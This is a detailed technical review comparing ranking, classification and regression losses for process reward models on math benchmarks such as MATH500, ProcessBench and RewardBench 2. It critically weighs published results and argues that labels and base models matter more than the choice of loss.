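Li and Li trained their reward models from a 7B DeepSeek model on the Math-Shepherd data. They then chose the best of 128 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a subset of MATH, with solutions from three language models. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly:

| Reward model | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
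|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| Outcome reward model | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| Squared error, right-or-wrong labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Squared error, tree-search values | 27.0 | 26.8 | 41.4 |
| Classification of each step | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| Ranking, ζ = 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| Ranking, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The paper's headline result is that ranking scored 51.4% with Llama's solutions, compared with 39.8% for classification. Classification was an unusually weak baseline there, since it scored below the outcome reward model, which reached 43.2%. Ranking's lead over that model was 8.2 points. Its lead over classification also depended on the number of solutions. With eight to choose from, the lead was 4 points (47.6% compared with 43.6%).

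With the other two language models, a margin of ζ = 4 gained 2.6 and 2.0 points over classification, or 13 and 10 problems. The margin behind the headline result, ζ = 2, did worse than classification with both. A developer would have to choose the margin before seeing the test results, and choosing ζ = 4 would reduce the headline model's gain to 8.0 points. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, both margins beat classification with all three language models, by 1.2 to 4.3 points.

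Ranking also did better than classification when the reward model guided a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step. With an 8B Llama model as the policy, the search solved 31.6% of MATH500 using the reward model trained by ranking and 26.4% using the one trained by classification. With a 7B Eurus model, the figures were 29.2% and 24.2%. These gains of about five points are more consistent than the best-of-128 results.

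Much of the benefit seems to come from the margin, which forces a wide gap between correct and wrong steps. Getting the correct steps in order evidently helps little without that gap. In a separate set of runs on the shorter solutions in the data, ranking without a margin scored 36.4%, 28.0% and 46.6% with the three language models. The first two scores are well below those for classification in the main table, though the training data differ slightly. A margin of 16 was too large and lowered Llama's score to 39.0%.

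Ranking the wrong steps among themselves, as the theorem recommends, lowered the three scores by 4.4, 2.6 and 2.2 points at ζ = 4. This is probably because Math-Shepherd counts every step after the first failure as wrong, which leaves no reliable information about the order of the wrong steps.

These results don't settle whether ranking Q-values works better than predicting them as numbers. The only model in the table that learned continuous Q-values was trained on tree-search estimates, and for those estimates Li and Li replaced half of the training solutions with new ones from a different policy. Its poor results could come from the estimates or the solutions rather than from predicting numbers. The starting model also mattered at least as much as the loss. With Llama's solutions and ζ = 4, results ranged from 39.4% to 55.0% across six starting models.

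### Making pairs from estimated Q-values

A closer comparison uses the same Q-value estimates either as numbers to predict or to form preference pairs. In *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, He, Shen and colleagues (2024) build a tree of possible steps and estimate each step's Q-value from sampled completions. They pair two steps that follow the same text only if their estimates differ by at least 0.375.

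The threshold removes most of the noise but also discards much of the data. With eight completions for each of the earlier steps, whose Q-values are 0.70 and 0.85, 18% of the untied comparisons would have the wrong order if there were no threshold. A threshold of 0.375 reduces this to 5% but discards 78% of all comparisons. He, Shen and colleagues found that raising the threshold helped up to a point, and that 0.5 was too high. They suggest that a threshold this high removes too many pairs of similar steps, from which the model learns fine distinctions.

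They complete both steps to full solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and sum a Bradley-Terry loss over all positions from the point where the solutions diverge. Given 64 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, the resulting reward model chose a correct one for 82.8% of GSM8K problems, against 74.9% for a model trained by classification on Math-Shepherd's labels. With a version of Mistral trained for mathematics, the lead shrank from 7.9 points to 0.6. The two reward models also learned from different data, so even the larger gain can't be attributed to the loss alone.

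Guan and colleagues select pairs by rank. At each point in the tree, they take the two candidate steps with the highest Q-values among those that led to a correct answer, and the two with the lowest among those that led to an incorrect answer. Matching each good step with each bad one gives four pairs, and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the four. Suppose six candidates have estimated Q-values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, −0.8 and −1. A regression model would be trained to predict all six values. The pairs use only the first two and last two candidates, and would be the same if the 0.9 were corrected to 0.6.

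Solutions with identical text before the last step rarely reach different answers, so for that step the team pairs whole solutions that may share only the problem. The scalar head limits scores to between −1 and 1, so the gap between two scores cannot exceed 2, which keeps the preference probability at or below 0.88.

*rStar-Math* compares this preference model with one trained by squared error on the Q-values. (It calls the second one PQM, the same abbreviation that Li and Li use for their unrelated ranking method.) Both guided a tree search with the same 7B policy:

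| Benchmark | Squared error | Preference pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 88.2 | 89.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 2.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | 62.9 | 65.3 | 2.4 |
| College Math | 57.6 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 95.0 | 0.4 |
| Gaokao 2023 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |

The preference model scored slightly higher on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the gain was one problem out of 30. All seven benchmarks test the same two trained models, so they provide less evidence than seven independent comparisons would. The experiment favors pairs, but it changed which steps were used as well as the loss, since the regression had to fit middling steps that the pairs leave out.

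These gains are a small part of what *rStar-Math* achieved. The whole system raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, while training on pairs instead of by regression contributed 1.2 points. Better Q-value estimates contributed more. With the policy held fixed, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% with the first round's preference model to 84.1% with the second's. The first model was trained on eight searches per problem and the second on 16, with a different policy writing the solutions. An outcome reward model reached 82.6%, less than either the regression or the pairwise step-level model, but it only chose among finished solutions and did not guide a search.

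*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of training by how often a reward model accepts a wrong step. Pairwise training lowered this rate only from 67.3% to 61.8%. It makes the most difference for steps that are sound except for one slip, which share nearly all their text with a correct step.

### What pairs of sibling steps leave out

Comparisons between steps that follow the same text don't change if a constant is added to all of those steps' scores, so each partial solution can have its own arbitrary offset, just as each prompt can with ordinary preference pairs. A model trained only on such pairs might score the better next step higher at each point but fail to show which of two different partial solutions is better.

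In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) add a small value head to a 7B policy and train the head in two stages on Q-values from a tree search. The first stage uses squared error, and the second uses a hinge loss on pairs of sibling steps. The second stage also trains the policy by direct preference optimization on those pairs, with an extra term that keeps the policy's implicit reward gaps close to the gaps in value.

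They then removed each loss for the value head in turn, and tested it in a beam search that kept either one or three partial solutions at each step. The Gaokao problems come from China's college entrance exam:

| Training of the value head | GSM8K, one kept | GSM8K, three kept | Gaokao 2023, one kept | Gaokao 2023, three kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses | 85.9 | 86.5 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Without the hinge loss | 85.4 | 85.2 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
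| Without squared error | 83.8 | 82.1 | 52.2 | 45.7 |

Keeping more partial solutions during search should improve accuracy, and it did when the model was trained with both the ranking loss and squared error. Without squared error, keeping more lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on the Gaokao problems. On MATH, with three partial solutions kept, removing squared error lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 56.7%. A search that keeps one partial solution compares only steps that follow the same text, as the training pairs do. A search that keeps three also has to compare steps that follow different texts, and the pairs include no such comparisons.

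Chen, Liao and colleagues conclude that the losses complement each other because squared error puts all steps in the tree on one scale, while the hinge loss makes it easier to choose between sibling steps. Removing squared error also removes a stage of training for the value head, which may account for some of the drop. But the missing stage wouldn't explain why a wider search made the results worse.

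The other ranking methods fix the scale differently. Li and Li use the baseline of 0, and Guan and colleagues pair whole solutions at the last step, so neither method ranks only sibling steps.

### When differences are easier to learn

Since the free offset can do harm, it may seem odd that anyone would discard it on purpose when numerical rewards are available. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, explain when this pays off. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of two parts:

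reward = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt)

The reward model can learn the first part of the reward, f, which measures how good the response is. The second part, b, is the same for all responses to a prompt and may be too complicated for the model to represent. In mathematics, b could be the difficulty of the problem. Pointwise training fits each reward by squared error, while pairwise training fits the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so b cancels.

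A small example shows the harm b can do. Suppose the reward model's only input is the length of a solution. An easy problem has solutions of one and two lines, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9. A hard problem has solutions of three and four lines, with rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. Within each problem, an extra line adds 0.1. A straight line fitted to all four rewards slopes downward, by 0.22 per line, because the harder problem has longer solutions. The pointwise model would therefore score the worse solution to each problem higher. The pairwise model would learn the correct slope of 0.1.

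Subtraction also discards information. If all the solutions to a problem are nearly the same length, the differences between their rewards are mostly noise, and subtracting one noisy reward from another doubles the variance of that noise. A pointwise model can still learn about length by comparing different problems, unless b distorts the comparison. Lee, Kim and colleagues prove bounds on the error of both methods for models that are weighted sums of fixed features. Only the pointwise bound contains terms for the error caused by b. But another term can be larger in the pairwise bound, because it grows when responses to the same prompt seldom differ in the features that matter, so neither method is always better.

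They confirmed the trade-off in a simulation where only 2% of the responses to each prompt differed from the rest in the one feature that affected their true value. With no prompt effect, the pointwise method made slightly better choices. As the prompt effect grew, the pairwise method caught up and then made much better choices. When no responses differed in that feature, the pairwise method had nothing to learn from and did far worse than the pointwise method, whatever the size of the prompt effect.

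The more realistic experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, with 1,000 responses to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues trained linear scorers on the language model's hidden states for 800 of the prompts, then used them to choose the best response to each of the other 200. They measured regret, the reward of the best available response minus the reward of the chosen one.

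With 512 scored responses per training prompt, pairwise training lowered regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%, depending on which reward model supplied the rewards. Across five random splits of the data, it was reliably better for all three reward models when there were at least 64 responses per prompt. Most preference datasets have far fewer responses per prompt, although a program can score any number of solutions to a math problem. The rewards here also came from a model rather than from checking the answers.

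An appendix tests the idea on mathematical reasoning, with a setup modeled on *rStar-Math*. Lee, Kim and colleagues estimated Q-values by tree search on 1,000 problems from American competitions. They then trained a small head on a frozen 7B Qwen model, either by squared error on the Q-values or with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs made from them. Each head guided a search on 100 test problems:

| Head | Squared error on Q-values | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs |
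|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

The differences are only one problem and three problems, measured with a single search seed. Each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so these results are consistent with no difference or a small advantage for regression. Lee, Kim and colleagues count them as additional evidence for pairs, which overstates the evidence. The results depended more on the choice of head than on the loss.

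Their simulation also suggests a way to avoid choosing between the two losses in advance. They trained on a weighted mix of both and picked the weight that gave the lowest pairwise loss on held-out prompts. As long as some responses to the same prompt differed in the respect that mattered, the mix performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods, whatever the size of the prompt effect. Nobody appears to have tried this with the Q-values of reasoning steps, though Chen, Liao and colleagues also found that the two losses worked best together there.

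## Do the gains hold outside the papers that report them?

Most of the evidence for ranking losses and token rewards comes from the papers that proposed them. Other researchers have since trained models with these methods as baselines. In those tests, models trained with ranking losses often find more mistakes than models trained with classification losses, but they don't reliably choose better solutions. The labels and the base model usually matter more than the loss. None of these tests includes the contrastive reward model of Nath and colleagues.

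### Ranking losses as other people's baselines

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of step-level judgment. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked it error-free, and the team kept a solution only if three experts agreed. A reward model must make the same judgment. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and error-free solutions, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

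Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained both a classifier and Li and Li's ranking model on the Math-Shepherd data. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, made the same comparison on 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions with new step labels from eight completions each. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* includes a third comparison. The best-of-n figures average over different policies and sample sizes, so they are comparable only within a row:

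| Test and base model | ProcessBench, classification | ProcessBench, ranking | Best-of-n on MATH500, classification | Best-of-n on MATH500, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8 | 30.2 | – | – |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 27.8 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |
| Lee, Hong and Lee, Qwen3 4B | 27.7 | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 23.8 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

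In the first three rows, ranking was 8 to 10 points better at locating mistakes. Two of those rows also have best-of-n results, and in both, ranking was slightly worse at choosing solutions. In the last row, ranking was worse at locating mistakes and better at choosing solutions.

Part of ranking's lead on ProcessBench may come from the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar 7B classifier trained on Math-Shepherd. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but found the mistake in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gives an F1 of 7.7. A higher cutoff would probably have raised that score without retraining.

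The third test also comes close to repeating Li and Li's main experiment. It used a 7B DeepSeek model, the Math-Shepherd data, a margin of 4 and the solutions Li and Li supplied. Li and Li found an 8-point lead for ranking on Llama-3-70B's solutions to MATH500. In the third test, which averages over 8 to 128 solutions, ranking scored 40.6% and classification 40.2%. The different averaging can't easily explain the smaller lead, because Li and Li's best ranking model already led by 4 points with eight solutions.

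Squared error did as well as ranking here, although it had done poorly in Li and Li's comparison. Across three base models and three policies, both averaged 32.2% on MATH500, while classification averaged 29.7%. The squared-error models were trained to predict right-or-wrong labels, so this result doesn't show whether training them to predict estimated Q-values would work as well.

### Labels against losses

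Lee, Hong and Lee also tested each of three losses with two kinds of label. Their new label doesn't require completions. A language model computes how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, then subtracts the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. A step that makes every answer more likely therefore gets a low score. This method used 98% fewer generated tokens than sampling completions.

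They tested the reward models on ProcessBench, on best-of-8 selection for MATH500, and on *PRMBench* (2025), which has 6,216 examples with 83,456 step labels covering many kinds of error. PRMBench's creators built it from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on that dataset from the comparison. Lee, Hong and Lee's models don't have this problem:

| Loss | Labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500 |
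|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Completions | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Classification | Answer probabilities | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 |
| Squared error | Completions | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Squared error | Answer probabilities | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Ranking | Completions | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Ranking | Answer probabilities | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2 |

On PRMBench, changing the labels added 11 to 20 points, while changing the loss made a difference of at most 7. On MATH500, the losses differ by at most 10 of the 500 problems when the labels are the same. Ranking's lead over classification on ProcessBench shrank from 10.2 points to 1.0 with the new labels. This fits the idea that ranking mainly protects against noisy labels, and suggests that it adds little once the labels improve. Lee, Hong and Lee invented the new labels but not the losses, so they had a reason to favor the conclusion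 that labels matter more than the loss, but no reason to favor a particular loss.

### Token rewards against plain Bradley-Terry

Token rewards from direct preference optimization (DPO) have also had an outside test. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained them and ordinary Bradley-Terry models on the same 80,000 general preference pairs, using the same base models. The table gives their accuracy on the mathematics part of *RewardBench 2* (2025), where a reward model must pick the one correct solution out of four, so guessing gives 25%:

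| Base model | Bradley-Terry | DPO token rewards | Bradley-Terry with consistency terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.1 | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40.4 | 50.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5 | 55.7 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 54.1 | 67.2 |

Token rewards were ahead by 10 to 13 points with the two smallest models but behind by 21 with the largest, so a gain on a small model can reverse on a larger one. The mathematics part has only 183 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

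The last column is Nikulkov's own method, which keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and adds two terms. Write r_t for the score at token t and r_T for the score at the last token. The added terms are

(r_t − r_T)² and (r_t − r_{t+1})²

summed over the response, with the later score treated as a constant. A squared error is lowest at the average, so the best r_t is the expected final score over all the ways the response might continue. That is a Q-value on the reward model's own scale, learned from ordinary preference pairs without any cosine or goal state.

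Given only the first half of each response, the plain Bradley-Terry models picked the preferred one 48% to 60% of the time, close to guessing. The added terms raised this to between 58% and 89% and barely changed accuracy on full responses. But they didn't consistently make the models better at choosing finished solutions in mathematics, where the effect in the table ranges from −11 to +8 points. Nikulkov also found that the errors in the intermediate scores were correlated with the scores themselves, so the scores only approximate expected values.

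On ProcessBench, the data had a much larger effect than the loss. Nikulkov's method scored 23.7 when trained on the general pairs and 44.9 when trained on mathematical solutions. Yuan and colleagues' implicit process rewards, trained on the same mathematical data, scored 43.2 with the DPO loss and 42.8 with cross-entropy. When Jia and colleagues retrained the implicit method on Math-Shepherd, it scored only 30.9 and 32.5 with their two base models.

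The base model matters at least as much as the loss. RewardBench 2 trained its own Bradley-Terry models with different base models and preference datasets. In mathematics, models built on the 7B Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat 70B models built on Llama, and neither dataset had a consistent advantage.

### What best-of-n leaves out

The Qwen team at Alibaba found that best-of-n can rank reward models in the opposite order from a test of their step-level judgment. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained four classifiers from the same 7B Qwen model and changed only the training data and the source of the labels. The best-of-8 figures average seven benchmarks:

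| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Among the last three models, those that were better at locating mistakes did worse in best-of-8. The differences are small, and all four models scored below majority voting, which reached 66.2. Even so, a developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have rejected the labels that produced the model best at finding errors.

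The two tests measure different things. Best-of-n counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A reward model that rejects such a solution judges the reasoning correctly, but it loses a point in best-of-n if it picks a solution with a wrong answer instead. The model trained on Math-Shepherd located the mistake in only 3.8% of these flawed solutions, so it rarely lost points this way.

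Many process reward models also behave like outcome reward models. Several open models gave the final step, which usually contains the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Best-of-n may reveal little about how models differ. In best-of-8, a 72B outcome model and a 72B process model from the Qwen team scored 68.9 and 69.3, but on ProcessBench they scored 38.9 and 78.3.

The rule for combining step scores can also distort the comparison. Suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Their product is 0.1 and their minimum is 0.2, so both rules give the solution a low score because the problem looked hard at the start. The last value, 1.0, already accounts for the whole solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on completions, while the product or minimum worked better for models trained on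 judgments of each step.

A model can score low on ProcessBench even when it works as intended, though. If it estimates Q-values, it should give a fairly high score to a wrong step that the policy usually recovers from, and ProcessBench counts that as an error.

How often correct answers come with wrong reasoning also depends on the policy and the judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each MATH500 solution with a reference, and found that such cases were very rare. The ProcessBench figure of 18.8% for MATH comes from solutions by older policies, judged by human experts. Newer policies may reason more soundly on these problems, or the automatic judge may miss mistakes that experts catch.

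### Why accuracy doesn't settle which reward model trains best

The Q-function Reward Model ranked pairs less accurately than its rivals but trained better policies. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a theoretical reason why this can happen. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences between the scores of the policy's responses, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from when those scores barely vary. They prove that low reward variance under the starting policy makes both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly.

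Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks every pair just as accurately, but its scores have a variance of about 0.0001. Some algorithms, including GRPO, divide by the standard deviation of the scores in each group of samples, which largely cancels this difference.

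Rescaling can't help if all the sampled solutions get the same score. If the policy solves a problem only 1% of the time, the scores from a perfect answer checker have a variance of about 0.01, and 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct solution. The policy could learn faster at first from a less accurate reward that gives credit for partial progress. This is the best theoretical argument for using Q-values in training, although it gives no reason to prefer one loss over another for estimating them.

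Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, different starting policies can need different reward models. A benchmark that ignores the policy therefore cannot identify the best reward model for training it.

RewardBench 2 found that benchmark scores for 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. Scores on the mathematics part predicted performance on GSM8K and MATH particularly well. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score.

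### What developers use now

Bradley-Terry remains the usual loss for training reward models that score whole responses. The RewardBench 2 team used it for all its models, and NVIDIA used a scaled version for its 2025 models. For models that score individual steps, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* notes that most are still trained with cross-entropy to classify each step separately, and treats Li and Li's ranking loss as the exception.

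Better labels have brought much larger gains than new losses. For their released models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if its completions and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. The resulting 7B model, trained with ordinary cross-entropy and more data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports 75.0 for a model of the same size trained on labels from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B itself scored higher than every trained process reward model in that comparison, including those with 72 billion parameters.

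That result favors a different kind of reward model, one that writes a critique before giving its verdict. In Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench this way, against 78.3 for their own 72B process reward model. The advantage depends on the model's ability to reason, since GPT-4o scored only 61.9. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 as a judge, while the highest-ranked ordinary reward model, from Skywork, scored 77.6. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA reports further gains from training critique-writing models on the same data as its ordinary ones. Writing critiques takes more compute, because the model generates them token by token, while an ordinary reward model only reads the response once.

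Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match the preference label. This reward replaces the Bradley-Terry loss, but there are only two possible verdicts, so a model can often guess the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones on NVIDIA's preference data. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and a 7B critique model did so with 44%. Adding a reward for agreeing with the main points of the human critique improved two smaller models.

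Automatic answer checking has become the standard reward for training policies on math problems with known answers. A learned reward now has to improve training beyond what that check achieves alone, which is a harder test than beating another learned reward.

One option is to rank solutions that the checker can't tell apart. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reward model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 103,000 pairs in which both solutions had correct answers. A language model had judged which solution's reasoning was sounder and better organized. The largest gains they report across several models and tasks are 19.3% from using the reward model to choose among samples and 3.9% from adding it to reinforcement learning, so typical gains are smaller.

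Learned scores also remain useful where no answer is available to check. A system choosing among sampled solutions at test time has no known answer to compare them with. Partial solutions have no final answer, so guiding a search requires an estimate of how likely each one is to succeed. A proof in ordinary prose has no single answer to check, although a program can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Even when the answers are known, the ProcessBench figures suggest that rewarding only the final answer would often reinforce wrong steps on Olympiad-level problems.

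### Where GSM8K and MATH stand

GSM8K and MATH no longer leave much room for a reward model to help. In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported that majority voting over eight samples from a 7B Qwen model solved 96.7% of GSM8K and 87.1% of MATH. At least one sample was correct on 98.1% and 92.0% of the problems, so a perfect reward model could have improved on voting by only 1.4 and 4.9 points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes GSM8K as saturated, along with the first version of RewardBench, where the best models exceed 95%.

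Nath and colleagues used a much weaker policy, which reached only 55.6% on MATH with voting over 50 samples. They reported a 7.9-point gain in best-of-50 selection. A gain that large would be impossible on MATH with the newer Qwen model's eight samples, unless the baseline reward model did worse than voting.

The differences between reward models also shrink as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues used the same six reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem from three policies:

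| Policy | Majority voting | Worst reward model | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 17.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 68.4 | 71.4 |

The gap between the best and worst reward models was 18 points with Mistral's solutions but 3 with Qwen's. The best one beat voting by 12.6 points with Mistral and by 0.8 points (four problems) with Qwen. A large gain on a weak 7B policy from 2024 may therefore reflect a real improvement in ranking, but the same size of gain can't be assumed for a current model. Harder problems would restore some room for improvement, but they are also where solutions with right answers most often contain wrong steps, so a test on them would need to check the reasoning as well as the answers.
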